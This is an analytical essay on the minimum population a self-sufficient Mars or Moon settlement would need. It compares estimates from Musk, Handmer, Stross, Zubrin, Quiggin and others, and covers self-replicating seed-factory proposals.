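Salotti's settlement can be small because its people give up most of modern industry. Elon Musk wants a city on Mars that keeps modern industry, and since 2014 he has repeatedly said it would need a million people. Handmer reached the same figure through a longer argument about labour.

### Musk's statements since 2014

In a 2014 interview with Ross Andersen for the magazine *Aeon*, Musk said that a sustainable and genetically diverse civilisation on Mars would need a million people. Industry explains so high a number better than genetics does, since even Smith's cautious recommendation was 40,000. Musk pointed out that the settlers would have to mine and refine all their materials in a place with no trees, no oil and no ready supply of oxygen or nitrogen. He thought a million people could rebuild the industrial base only with an "incredible amount of productivity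 per person", so by his account a million is already an optimistic figure.

Musk also calculated how many flights the move would take, assuming a population of one million. At 100 passengers a ship, that is 10,000 trips. He expected about ten cargo trips for every passenger trip, which brings the total to roughly 100,000.

Musk presented a fuller plan to a space congress in Mexico in September 2016, and its timetable gave Davis (2016) the headline *A million people in 40 to 100 years*. Musk's 2017 paper, based on the talk, kept both the population and the timetable. Jenkins (2017) recounts in *How Elon Musk Plans to Create a ‘Self-Sustaining City’ on Mars* that Musk thought a self-sustaining civilisation would almost certainly follow if a ticket cost about as much as a median American house, then around $200,000. That claim is about how many people would go, not how many a city needs. Ships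 can leave for Mars only every 26 months or so, so making 10,000 passenger trips in 40 to 100 years would mean sending between 220 and 540 passenger ships each time.

In March 2025 Musk added a cargo estimate, telling a podcast that the city would need "on the order of a million people, maybe a million tons of cargo" and could be built in 20 years, the Washington Examiner reported. Two months later, in a talk at SpaceX's base in Texas, he called the tonnage a guess, saying it might be 10 million and that he hoped it was not 100 million. He also warned that the city could not lack anything, even "the equivalent of vitamin C" (kyiv.news, 2025). SpaceX stated on its website that the city would need more than a million people and "millions of tonnes" of cargo, according to Fox 29's *Elon Musk unveils SpaceX's latest plans for colonizing Mars*.

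Handmer says SpaceX wants each ship to land 150 tonnes of cargo on Mars. At that rate, the 100,000 trips in Musk's 2014 figures would deliver roughly 15 million tonnes, or 15 tonnes per settler, compared with one tonne per settler in his 2025 figure. In the Texas talk, Musk hoped to work up to 1,000 or 2,000 ships at every launch opportunity. A fleet of 2,000 from the start would make 18,000 trips over the nine opportunities in 20 years. If 10,000 of those trips carried people, the other 8,000 could deliver 1.2 million tonnes. A million tonnes is therefore close to the most the fleet could deliver in that time, but this does not show that a city could become self-sufficient with that much cargo.

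The number became a condition of Musk's pay in 2026. In January, SpaceX's board granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 equal parts. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026) reported the terms in May, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. He receives each part only if SpaceX has reached a certain market value, $7.5 trillion for the last part, and has established a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants". Gioino (2026), in *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX*, notes that the company gave no timeline. A permanent colony of a million people would apparently meet the condition even if it still bought all its computer chips from Earth.

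Musk has explained why the population must be large, but he has not offered a calculation that gives a million rather than 300,000 or five million.

### Handmer's labour argument

Handmer estimates that moving one worker to Mars would cost more than a million dollars, and that keeping that worker alive and equipped could cost $10 million a year in the first decade. Almost any work that can be done on Earth would therefore be cheaper to do there, including design, testing, training, software and the remote operation of any machine that can tolerate a delay of 5 to 40 minutes. Handmer imagines a settler describing a new tool in a voice message at night and finding a 3D-printed prototype in the morning, designed and tested by engineers on Earth.

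The work left for people on Mars is mostly building the city, and Handmer thinks they can do it fast enough only if they specialise. A general workshop can make nearly any part, but slowly, so he would keep one for emergencies. Important products would move to a pilot plant and then to mass production. In the workshop people handle the parts themselves, in the pilot plant they run the machines that make the parts, and in mass production they assemble those machines. Each step reduces the labour per part but needs a bigger market, because a production line that could supply bearings to a million people would stand idle most of the year in a town of a thousand.

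How far to mechanise each job depends on cost. Handmer describes a U-shaped curve in which a process is most expensive when it is entirely manual or entirely mechanised. Manual work takes many people, while a fully automatic machine has to handle every fault and unusual case by itself. Handmer's cordless drill cost only $26 because a person aims it and notices when something is wrong. The Curiosity rover cost $2 billion, and its drill has sometimes been out of action for a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the rover does much more than drill, but it shows why costs rise again as a process nears full mechanisation.

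The cheapest mix of labour and machines has shifted towards machines as technology has improved. It would shift further on Mars, because labour there costs so much more than on Earth, though Handmer does not expect full automation. Every industry would then need fewer people than its counterpart on Earth, which is the main reason his figure for Mars is lower than the population of any country that makes everything for itself.

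Handmer would save labour on maintenance too. A compressor on Earth may need an hour of upkeep for every ten hours of use. He wants imported machines to need perhaps a hundredth of the usual maintenance, and settlers to replace broken machines instead of repairing them. That makes sense while factories on Earth supply the replacements. After the ships stopped, throwing machines away would raise *δ*, the yearly retirement rate. Handmer's plan partly offsets this by stockpiling the broken machines, which are easier to make into new ones than raw dirt.

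The plan depends on Earth for people as well. Its settlers arrive fully trained and at their most productive, few are children, and some go home to retire. The population grows so fast that people with more than ten years on Mars always make up less than a tenth of it. Suppose, as an illustration, that 90 per cent of the inhabitants work at this stage, but only 50 per cent do once the city has an ordinary share of children and old people. A city of a million would eventually go from 900,000 workers to 500,000. It would also have to take over the design, software and training that Earth had provided. A million people might therefore be enough to run the city's industry when the ships stopped, but too few a generation later.

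### From 100 million to one million

Handmer bases his population estimate on what industry needs on Earth. His blog post *A roadmap to an industrially self-sufficient Mars base in the minimum time* (2017) puts this at between 10 and 100 million people for an economy that can do everything from mining to making computers. In his book, he goes through the 30 most populous countries and finds only six that might manage this. The smallest is South Korea, with 51 million people, which he counts as part of a larger East Asian bloc. He thinks South Korea would not come close to surviving on Mars, where so much of its effort would go into providing air and warmth.

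This evidence suggests a population well above 50 million. Handmer reduces this to one million by assuming that technology improves a great deal, and he admits that the figure involves "some hand waving". In the blog post, he says a million is probably correct to within an order of magnitude, which gives a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

In the book, immigration raises the population from 100 to a million over four decades, while better technology lowers the critical population, the number needed for autarky, from perhaps 100 million to a million. The estimate of a million is the point where these two trends meet. The table below is an illustration, not Handmer's own calculation. It keeps his tenfold population growth per decade and changes only the rate at which technology improves.

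| Fall in the critical population over 40 years | Years until the city reaches it | Population at that point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 million |
| Tenfold | 48 | About 6.3 million |
| A hundredfold, as Handmer supposes | 40 | 1 million |
| A thousandfold | 34 | About 270,000 |
| Ten-thousandfold | 30 | 100,000 |

If the critical population falls in proportion to the labour each product takes, reducing it a hundredfold in 40 years requires output per worker to rise by about 12 per cent a year. Handmer notes that machinery has raised productivity by a couple of orders of magnitude since the industrial revolution. Mars would have to repeat that gain in four decades. He cites China's growth of 12 per cent a year as a precedent for rapid improvement, but China could adopt methods that richer countries had already developed, and nobody yet knows how to run a steel mill on Mars.

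Salotti's formula requires a smaller reduction in labour. With a sharing exponent of 0.5, the minimum population is proportional to the square of the work required, so a tenfold reduction in labour would cut it from 100 million to a million. Productivity would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year to achieve this, if the formula holds for populations that large.

Handmer treats the figure of a million as open to revision. Later in the book he supposes that 20 years after the first landings the best estimate might still be 10 million. Improvements in mining and manufacturing could then bring it below a million, and perhaps below tens of thousands, until a single fleet could deliver a complete self-sufficient town. Mars might end up with thousands of such towns without its total population ever reaching 10 million. The estimate is in effect a forecast of how quickly machines will replace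 labour, and Handmer acknowledges its uncertainty.

### Checking the growth rate

A population that starts at 100 and doubles every 26 months would reach a million in about 29 years, not the roughly 40 years that Handmer gives. That growth takes 13.3 doublings, and 13.3 times 26 months is 28.8 years. After 40 years at that rate, the population would be about 36 million.

The slip probably comes from converting the doubling rate into growth per decade. Handmer treats doubling at every launch opportunity as very roughly tenfold growth per decade, but it is about 25-fold. Tenfold growth per decade turns 100 people into a million in 40 years, and it requires the population to rise by only 65 per cent between launch opportunities. The blog post has a related problem, because it gets to a million with about 20 doublings, which is right only if the settlement starts with one person.

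With the corrected growth rate, the city would become self-sufficient sooner but at a larger size, because immigration would have outpaced improvements in technology. If the population really doubled every 26 months and technology improved at the pace Handmer supposes, the two trends would meet after about 32 years, at 2.6 million people.

Handmer got a third answer by simulating the growth of SpaceX's fleet. Ten people land in 2027, and the population passes a million in 2050, after ships have delivered 620,000 tonnes of cargo. This requires the population to nearly triple, on average, at each launch opportunity. The dates are already out of reach, since in mid-2026 SpaceX was aiming for uncrewed cargo flights in 2028 at the earliest. More importantly, Handmer assumes that cargo per new settler falls from 90 tonnes for the first ten people to half a tonne, because local industry supplies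 the rest. The simulation shows how many people the ships could carry if industry on Mars developed on schedule, so it isn't evidence that industry would develop that quickly.

### Zubrin's alternative of centuries of trade

Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, expects a Mars city to depend on trade for a very long time. According to Handmer's summary of *The Case for Mars*, Zubrin's best-known book, industrial independence would take millions of people and many centuries, and until then settlers would buy light, valuable goods from Earth. According to *There Is a Planet B*, a 2024 review in The New Atlantis, the settlers in Zubrin's more recent book, *The New World on Mars*, make heavy goods locally and minimize imports, but still rely on Earth's advanced industry for a very long time, perhaps permanently.

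The settlers therefore need something to sell. Zubrin suggests supplying miners in the asteroid belt, who could send metals such as rhodium back to Earth. He expects inventions to be the most important export. Labour would be scarce on Mars, as it was in nineteenth-century America, so the settlers would have to invent labour-saving machines, and they could license the patents on Earth.

Handmer and Zubrin agree that scarce labour would drive invention, but disagree about what to do in the meantime. Handmer thinks that Zubrin's pioneers and homesteaders would be too unproductive to expand their industry and would stay dependent indefinitely. He wants the city to become self-sufficient within a few decades because for part of that time it would be too large to evacuate but too small to survive alone. Under Zubrin's plan, that period would last centuries.

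A city like Zubrin's could use royalties to buy computer chips only while Earth was able to make and ship them. However rich it became, it would fail Musk's test, which is whether the city could keep growing if the ships stopped for any reason. Zubrin may still be right about the pace, since his timetable does not need productivity to rise a hundredfold in 40 years, and a town that can import its most complicated parts could thrive with far fewer than a million people.

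### Designs for 1,000 and a million residents

Two published designs show how much a planned settlement might still import. *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony* (Donofrio and Kirk, 2021) starts with robots, nuclear generators, spacesuits, advanced electronics and 445 tonnes of shelters and other equipment from Earth. The colonists also bring 250 tonnes of food and plants to last until the next delivery. They make their own metals, plastics, glass and fabrics from the beginning. Later they also make shelters, suits and generators, but food remains a large import for decades, and advanced electronics may too.

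Donofrio and Kirk do not regard this colony as self-sufficient. They expect self-sufficiency to become possible only when the population reaches the hundreds of thousands, at least 25 to 50 years later. Their population figure is lower than Musk's, but they don't explain how they arrived at it either.

The larger design, Donofrio and Kirk's *City NPC* (2021), houses a million people in lava tubes and roofed craters. The city grows its own food and makes its own steel, glass and concrete. Its imports from Earth include 40 nuclear reactors, 100 industrial 3D printers, tower cranes, tunnelling machines, 88 pods for a high-speed transit system, and chickens, rabbits and goats with frozen sperm for breeding. In the budget, imports fall to less than half a billion dollars in the later decades, but not to zero.

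Most of these are one-off purchases, but the reactors' core units need replacing every seven years, so a city with 40 reactors would use up almost six cores a year. The $50 billion that Donofrio and Kirk allow for reactors is the cost of shipping 40 of them once, at 2,500 tonnes each and $500 a kilogram. Unless the city learned to build the cores itself, which is much harder than making steel or concrete, it would start to lose power within seven years of the last delivery. The city would then meet the condition in Musk's share award but not the renewal condition.

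The design's population figures are also inconsistent. Twenty ships carrying 100 passengers each, arriving about every two years, bring 10,000 people a decade. Donofrio and Kirk say that this fills the city in about 90 years, but the ships would deliver only 90,000 people in that time. For the city to grow from roughly 5,000 people to a million, births would also have to exceed deaths by about 3.9 per cent of the population every year, compared with the 2 per cent that Handmer gives as the peak growth rate of the world's population. Without any natural growth, the city would need about 11 times as many ships.

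### Feeding a million people

Food is the part of the problem that researchers have studied at this scale. Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modelled a settlement that grows from about 12 people to a million through immigration and births. Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes their 2019 study. The five main things the settlers consume are energy, water, oxygen, building material and food. They could extract the first four from the Martian surface in practical amounts, but would have to grow their food. Cannon and Britt proposed high-calorie crops, insects such as house crickets, and meat or fish grown from cells in tanks. They concluded that a million people could become self-sufficient within 100 years.

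That conclusion covers consumables. Cannon and Britt took the growth plan from Musk, so their result does not support a million over any other number. It also does not show that the settlers could make the pumps, sensors and tanks that their farms would wear out.

Even the food result depends on biology that nobody has tested on Mars. In another experiment involving the same two researchers, described in the Smithsonian article, plants soon died and earthworms suffocated in simulated Martian soil. Crop diseases could also ruin harvests. The supply of future workers is uncertain too, because nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in 38 per cent of Earth's gravity.

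Estimates of the farmland needed differ widely. Donofrio and Kirk allow 15,000 hectares for a million people, or 150 square metres each, which they calculate would provide nearly 2,500 calories per person per day. With the crop yields they list, one harvest a year would provide only about 690, so they must be counting on between three and four harvests. Handmer suggests about an acre per person, which is 27 times as much land. At that rate, a city of a million would have to build and maintain roughly 4,000 square kilometres of pressurised greenhouses, and the labour would add to the population required.

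### The turn towards a Moon city

In 2026 Musk put the Moon ahead of Mars in his plans. SpaceX would prioritise a "self-growing city" there, which he thought it could build within a decade, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*. In his 2017 paper he had preferred Mars because the Moon is smaller, has fewer resources and no atmosphere, and its day lasts 28 Earth days. His figure of a million people still refers to Mars. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June, describes a presence on the Moon as a "stepping stone" to a civilisation on Mars.

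The Moon is much quicker to reach than Mars, which would make a young city easier to supply and rescue, but becoming self-sufficient might be harder there. Handmer's sequence of industries starts with gases because they are easier to collect than ores. Settlers on Mars can take carbon and oxygen from the air and combine them with hydrogen from water to make fuel and then plastics, which could make up most of the mass of a robot arm. Settlers on the Moon would have to get their carbon some other way.

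When Handmer began his book, he thought that these raw materials made Mars the easiest place in space to industrialise. He became less sure as he wrote, because building a complete industry takes so much effort that it may outweigh the differences between Mars and the Moon. If so, a self-sufficient city on the Moon would also need something like a million people. A city built there within ten years could grow quickly, but its growth would almost certainly depend on supplies from Earth.

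## The case for a hundred million or more

Charles Stross estimated in 2010 that maintaining present technology takes between 100 million and a billion people. He concluded that colonising Mars might be practical, but only if it could start with a hundred million people. Handmer reaches a million by assuming that industry will come to need far less labour than it does today, which Stross did not assume.

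### Stross's two bounds

The upper bound is roughly the number of people who already kept modern industry running. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, Stross counts the populations of the European Union and the North American free-trade area, and adds Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. He leaves out most of China because more than half its people still lived by farming. The blog's own guess is that a billion people, mostly from richer countries, would be about 15 per cent poorer if they were the whole world's population, since poor countries supply raw materials and buy exports. This isn't much of an objection to Stross's figure, because people could be 15 per cent poorer and still know how to build a jet engine.

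The lower bound is harder to justify. Stross allows half a million people for civil aviation. He also mentions the extraction of raw materials, from crude oil to rare metals such as yttrium, and the universities that would train everyone's successors, but he does not add these up. If half of 100 million people work, the workforce is a hundred times the size of his aviation sector. That seems reasonable for a modern economy, but it could easily be several times too large or too small.

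Stross's argument about complexity is stronger. In the extracts published by Equitable Growth, he points out that the crew of an early nineteenth-century sailing ship could maintain it in every significant way with the tools and skills on board. No airline crew could do that for its aircraft. Cars and phones have also become much harder to make, though they look much the same from the outside. Stross thinks it takes hundreds of people, if not thousands, to design and build a spacesuit. In Salotti's settlement of 110 people, two or three clothes-makers would apparently do this work. The settlers could bring a finished design, which would save some of the work, but they would still have to make the fabrics, seals and valves.

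### Replacing 500 experts

Stross's niche of 500 experts needs 20 recruits a year, which implies an average career of 25 years. That is short for someone who qualifies at 25, but some people change jobs, fall ill or die young. An average career of 40 years would reduce the number of recruits needed to 12 or 13 a year, and an average of ten years would raise it to 50.

Trainers and drop-outs add to the number of people the niche occupies. Suppose, with invented figures, that training takes five years and that a quarter of the trainees leave, on average halfway through. Producing 20 experts a year then requires about 27 new trainees a year, with about 117 in training at any time. With one teacher for every ten trainees, the niche of 500 experts occupies roughly 630 people.

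Training is a heavier burden in a smaller niche. Ten experts with the same career length need a successor only every two and a half years, so they would have two or three trainees at a time. Someone still has to teach them the whole subject, and preparing a course for three people takes about as long as for thirty.

### From specialities to a population

Stross's reasoning suggests a general formula:

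*population = S × m ÷ w*

*S* is the number of specialities, *m* is the smallest pool of people that can sustain each one, and *w* is the share of the population that works. The formula assumes that every worker has one speciality. The starting case has 20,000 specialities, pools of 500 people and half the population working, which gives a population of 20 million. All the inputs below are illustrative, and each row changes only one of them from the starting case.

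| Change from the starting case | Population |
|---|---|
| None | 20 million |
| 5,000 specialities | 5 million |
| 100,000 specialities | 100 million |
| Pools of 50 | 2 million |
| Pools of five | 200,000 |
| 40 per cent of people work | 25 million |
| Only one worker in five belongs to a specialist pool | 100 million |

The working share matters least, because it can hardly change by more than a factor of two. The number of specialities varies widely with how finely one divides the work, and welding might count as one speciality or thirty. But finer divisions also make each pool smaller, so the product of *S* and *m* is less arbitrary than either number alone.

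Stross's lower bound of 100 million people is hard to reach with specialists alone. At 500 people per speciality, it would take 100,000 specialities, and he refers only to "thousands" of skilled graduate occupations. Five thousand such occupations would employ 2.5 million people, or 5% of the 50 million workers in a population of that size. The other 95% would have to be needed for other work, such as mining, farming, building or driving lorries. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many ordinary workers it takes to support each specialist, and that number falls as machines improve.

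A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on *The Tasmania Effect* (Farrell, 2010), a post on the blog Crooked Timber that took up Stross's question. The reader doubted that anything like 100 million people had rare, hard-to-replace knowledge, and pointed out that many jobs take only a few weeks to learn.

A speciality can probably survive with far fewer than 500 people if the only danger is that they die. If each specialist has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during the five years it takes to train a replacement, a settlement with one specialist in each of 20,000 fields would lose about 500 fields in that time. With two in each it would lose about 12, and with four it would most likely lose none. These odds assume the deaths are unrelated, but four people in the same laboratory could all die in one fire. Still, when a speciality needs hundreds of people, the main reason is usually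 the amount of work.

Some specialists also need a large population to get enough practice. If one person in 100,000 needs surgery for a particular disorder each year, and a surgeon must operate 20 times a year to stay competent, then one surgeon needs a population of two million, and a team of four needs eight million. A settlement could survive with worse surgery, or none, for rare disorders, but it would not meet Stross's criterion of being able to do everything that people can do now.

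### Computer chips

Chips are probably the hardest product for a small population to make. They require very pure materials and extremely precise machines, and nearly every other industry uses chips. Marshall Brain's *Imagining Elon Musk’s Million-Person Mars Colony*, an online book from about 2017, tries to list the people involved. Separate groups design a chip's architecture, lay out its transistors, develop the manufacturing process, design the factory, run it, and build the machines that go inside it. Brain expects each group to number in the thousands.

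His first approximation is 50,000 people for chips, phones, computers and data centres together, though he says a proper figure would take months of analysis. For technology, health care and manufacturing combined, he suggests 200,000. A city of a million with half its people working could just about supply that many, leaving three other workers for every two specialists. At the career length in Stross's example, it would have to train 8,000 new specialists a year.

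The figure of 50,000 looks low. In 2024 the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, had more than 40,000 employees. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, had more than 70,000. Those figures leave out most of the companies that design chips, and the suppliers of lenses, gases and silicon. But both companies serve the whole world, so a settlement that wanted a few million chips a year would need far fewer people to assemble machines and run factories. It could not cut the engineering staff nearly as much, because designing a machine takes the same effort whether the factory orders one or a hundred.

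Brain makes the task harder than Stross does by requiring the settlers to keep up with Earth's progress in chips. *What Is the Minimum Size for a Planetary Settlement?* (2010), a reply to Stross by a mathematician and science-fiction fan, instead proposes going back to the technology of the *Mad Men* era, around 1960, with computers that store data in small magnetic rings. The author suspects that this would take far fewer people, and adds that microchips are light enough to import. A settlement that imported chips would no longer be self-sufficient, but one that relied on the older computers might be. The 1960s proposal is close to Salotti's "frugal" society, for which his formula gave about 28,000 people.

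Chris Crawford, a designer of strategy games, argues in *The Economics of Colonization* (2010) that even the technology of 1830 would require about 12 million people. He bases this on the United States of that year, which he takes as a fairly self-sufficient economy. He considers the size of the workforce a tighter limit than knowledge, since a big steel mill takes hundreds of people to operate, however much they know. If settlers arrived with better equipment than they could replace, their technology would decline as the equipment wore out, until the population had grown enough to stop the decline.

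But 12 million is just how many people the United States happened to have in 1830, and a smaller population might have managed. Another reader pointed out in the discussion at Crooked Timber that a country can grow tenfold without changing its technology. Crawford believed that well over 90 per cent of Americans in 1830 worked on farms. If so, roughly a million people or fewer did everything else, and better crops alone would have reduced the total needed.

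### How much a manual can teach

Several of Stross's critics thought that a good library would remove most of the problem. One wrote under Farrell's post that nearly all relevant knowledge is available in writing, so people could re-establish any skill they lost. Another noted that every machine was first built without a manual, which suggests that rebuilding it with one should be easier. The reply was that the original inventors had other experts around them and a working industry to buy parts from, and were usually inventing only one thing.

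Tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that manuals do not fully record, makes the work slower than one would expect from the library. In the same discussion, a reader recalled a radio interview with an archaeologist who wanted to sew leather with boar bristles, as cobblers once did. He had several detailed descriptions, some from the seventeenth century, but never got it right until an old cobbler showed him how in a few minutes. The sociologist Harry Collins found much the same in British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. None managed it from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one working.

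Farrell thought that losses in teaching might give Stross's argument an additional twist. He quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how cultures evolve, on Joseph Henrich's explanation of why Tasmanians had such a simple set of tools when Europeans arrived. In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than their model, but a few do better. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one will match or surpass the original, and the next generation then copies that person. In a small group even the best copy tends to be slightly worse, so the skill decays. A group keeps the skill if

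*N > e^(α/β − 0.577)*

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* (alpha) is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, and *β* (beta) measures how widely learners vary. If *α* is six times *β*, the group needs about 230 learners. If it is eight times *β*, the group needs about 1,700, and at ten times it needs about 12,400. These ratios are illustrations, but they show that a modest improvement in teaching can greatly reduce the number of people required.

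Manuals and videos improve teaching, so the model also gives some support to Stross's critics. It leaves out that engineers rely on measuring parts against drawings to find the badly made ones. Farrell found the Tasmanian argument plausible but would not vouch for it, because it seemed to rest more on modelling than on evidence.

Pakistan's nuclear programme came up in the discussion as a case of people mastering a difficult technology from documents. A. Q. Khan's team built uranium centrifuges using papers he had taken from the European company Urenco and what he remembered of working there. Another reader replied that Pakistan was a huge country, had engineers with foreign experience, and bought many of the difficult components abroad. It had also chosen one goal and spent heavily on it. A settlement could probably recover a lost skill this way, but it would not have the resources to recover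 hundreds at once.

A library, perhaps with AI systems to explain it, is therefore a good reason to accept fewer specialists in each trade. Four glassmakers with manuals may preserve the skill as safely as ten without them. But people would still have to make the glass, so a library does little to reduce the part of Stross's estimate that comes from the amount of work.

### Generalists and fewer products

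A settlement could also train each person in several specialities. One of Farrell's readers thought that broader training in key professions would allow a much smaller society with only a modest loss of quality. This would work best for skills needed only occasionally, because if 500 people already do a job full-time, teaching them three other jobs does not free any of them to do them.

Even for occasional skills, training time reduces the saving from giving each person several specialities. Suppose people can train and work between the ages of 20 and 60, and each speciality takes five years to learn. Someone with one speciality works for 35 years, while someone with four works for only 20. Giving everyone four would reduce the number of people needed to fill the pools by a factor of about 2.3 rather than four, although the saving would be larger for related specialities that share some training.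 Generalists also lose time switching between jobs, and they get less practice at each, which matters most for skills learned by doing.

Cutting the number of products is more promising. Brain cites Walmart's figure of 142,000 items in a large store, and nobody needs all of them to survive. Some of Farrell's readers argued that an economy could drop much of what it makes without becoming less advanced. Crawford replied that people would never agree on what to drop, so somebody would have to impose a list, and command economies "never work very well". A small market might reduce the number of products without a planner. In a 2019 Stack Exchange discussion, recorded in *Timeline for How many people are necessary to maintain modern civilisation?*, one user noted that fewer customers would mean much less variety in cars, phones and furniture. Another imagined a team of 20 making one or two cars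 a year by hand, but thought an iPhone would be out of reach for a long time.

Making fewer versions of a product saves labour but removes few specialities. A country that makes one model of diesel locomotive needs people who understand engine alloys, generators and electric motors, just as a country that makes ten models does. To need fewer specialities, it would have to give up diesel locomotives and go back to steam.

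Rival producers also help an economy find and preserve tacit knowledge. One of Farrell's readers mentioned factories that had the same equipment and plans but very different productivity and quality. An economy with several factories can find out which is best and send people there to learn. If it has only one, it may never discover that the factory performs badly, and if the people who know how to run it die, their replacements have nowhere else to learn.

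### An estimate from trade

The economist John Quiggin took up the question for a different reason, to calm fears about falling birth rates. In *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* (John Q, 2025), he uses projections in which the world's population falls to a billion around 2400, and asks whether that would be enough for a modern economy. He points out that in the late twentieth century the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, made nearly everything they needed except some raw materials. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980.

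Quiggin then makes a lower estimate from American trade, which he puts at about 20 per cent of the country's output. He starts with 400 million Americans and supposes that another 100 million people abroad produce what the United States imports. He adds 100 million more to supply those workers with what America does not provide, for a total of 600 million. The US population is closer to 340 million, and in the same proportions the total would be about 510 million.

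Both figures estimate how many people would be enough. Neither shows that a smaller group would fail, so both are compatible with Stross's lower bound and even with Musk's million. They may also leave out some essential suppliers. For example, a Taiwanese factory that sells chips to Americans uses Dutch machines, but the sale of those machines to Taiwan is not part of US trade. Trade shares also measure value, so they can understate the importance of a cheap part that an expensive machine can't run without, as closure by mass can.

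Quiggin cites Stross's 100 million as the low end of the range and says this figure might rise in a society with more complex technology. One of his readers expected it to fall instead, and guessed that with the right automation and smaller factories, 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilisation on their own.

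## The case for machines in place of settlers

Settlers do most of the work in the estimates so far, so better machines would lower nearly all of those estimates. Some engineers would go much further and send a seed factory, a starting set of machines meant to make most of its own replacements and additions from local materials. A factory that could do this without help would need no settlers. A NASA summer study produced a detailed design in 1980, and four NASA scientists later worked out a cheaper way to begin.

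### The 1980 seed factory

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that weighs 100 tonnes when it lands on the Moon and then makes 100 tonnes of its own components a year. Mining robots dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the site, and five paving robots melt soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. On this floor, one section extracts chemical elements from the soil, another makes parts, and a third assembles the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells supplies the power. The factory takes a year to unpack and measures 120 metres across. It grows outwards over the filled-in pit.

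The team chose 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have carried very roughly that much, and partly because some of the equipment was already close to its smallest practical size. Their estimates for the separate components total 63 to 146 tonnes, with the section that makes parts ranging from 137 kilograms to 20.4 tonnes. The team called such numbers crude and offered the design as a proof of principle.

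If every factory builds one copy of itself a year, the number of factories doubles annually. The first year is spent unpacking, so after ten working years there are 512 factories making 51,200 tonnes a year. If all the factories instead work together on each new one, every addition starts contributing sooner, and there are about 12,400 factories after ten years. After 18 years, output reaches 3.7 billion tonnes a year, close to the figure the team used for humanity's entire industrial output.

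These figures leave out wear, but wear hardly matters at this speed. A factory that makes its own mass every year and loses 5 per cent of its equipment to wear still grows by 95 per cent. If it took 20 years to make its own mass, the same yearly losses would use up everything it made. So the case for a seed factory depends mainly on how fast it can make its own mass.

### The parts that come from Earth

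A factory can copy itself without imports only if it can make every kind of part it contains, which is called full closure. The team thought this was possible in principle. They cited an argument that all existing machines contain a finite number of parts, which a finite number of operations can make, so a finite set of machines can make every machine. This is true, but the set might be as large as Earth's industry. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledge that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

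A machine added to make a missing part may contain other parts that the factory cannot make. The list of parts ends only if each kind requires, on average, less than one further kind. For example, if the first design had 10,000 kinds of part, the complete list would have 20,000 if each kind required half a further kind on average, and 100,000 if each required nine tenths.

Raw materials present a similar problem. The team's design uses 18 chemical elements, and to get enough of all of them the factory would have to process 45 tonnes of lunar soil for each tonne of equipment. If the equipment contained the 84 elements used by American industry, the figure would be nearly 3,000 tonnes. In both cases, 2 to 14 tonnes would be enough for 90 per cent closure, so the factory would process most of the soil to supply the last 10 per cent.

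Earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves had put achievable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", which might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The team thought importing these parts might often be cheaper than making them, but the imports would have to grow with the factory. If vitamin parts made up 4 per cent of output, the first 100 tonnes would need four tonnes from Earth, and the 51,200 tonnes made in the tenth year would need about 2,050 tonnes, or roughly 80 Apollo missions by the team's own measure.

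### Metzger's generations of machines

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a much smaller set of machines. The set cannot copy itself, weighs 7.7 tonnes and draws about 64 kilowatts. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. People on Earth operate the robots with a delay of about two and a half seconds.

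The first set of machines builds a second generation out of poor alloys, so the new machines must be 2.5 times as heavy to do the same work. Later generations gradually recover the lost quality. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting over with the machinery of the 1700s and getting back to that of the 2000s within a few decades. Industry could develop faster on the Moon than it did on Earth because engineers already know how to make most of the technology.

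| Generation | What it can make | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Arrive inside finished machines | Remote |
| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Finished units from Earth | Remote |
| 2.5 | Also plastics, rubbers and some chemicals | A few crude components made locally | Remote |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | 90 per cent local, but chips from Earth | Remote, with trials of autonomy |
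| 4 | Advanced materials, chip-making machines | 95 per cent local | Mostly autonomous, closely supervised |
| 5 | Large-scale production, including chips | 99 per cent local | Autonomous, loosely supervised |
| 6 | Everything it needs | 100 per cent local | Nearly full autonomy |

If each generation lasts two years and the machines run at full speed, 41 tonnes of equipment landed from Earth in total leads to as much as 40,000 tonnes of industry and 100,000 robots on the Moon. Running the machines at half speed cuts the landed mass to 12 tonnes, but the final industry weighs only 156 tonnes and has 60 robots. It could keep growing, about eight years behind the faster plan.

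Imports stay this low only if lunar industry starts making its own electronics on schedule. If it never made its own chips, deliveries from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry. Metzger and colleagues set the percentages in the table as targets and did not model how to reach them. They expect that after a couple of decades of progress, robots will build lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, as easily as people build them on Earth. That is a lot to expect, given the size of ASML's workforce, although the first lunar chips could be much cruder than the best ones on Earth.

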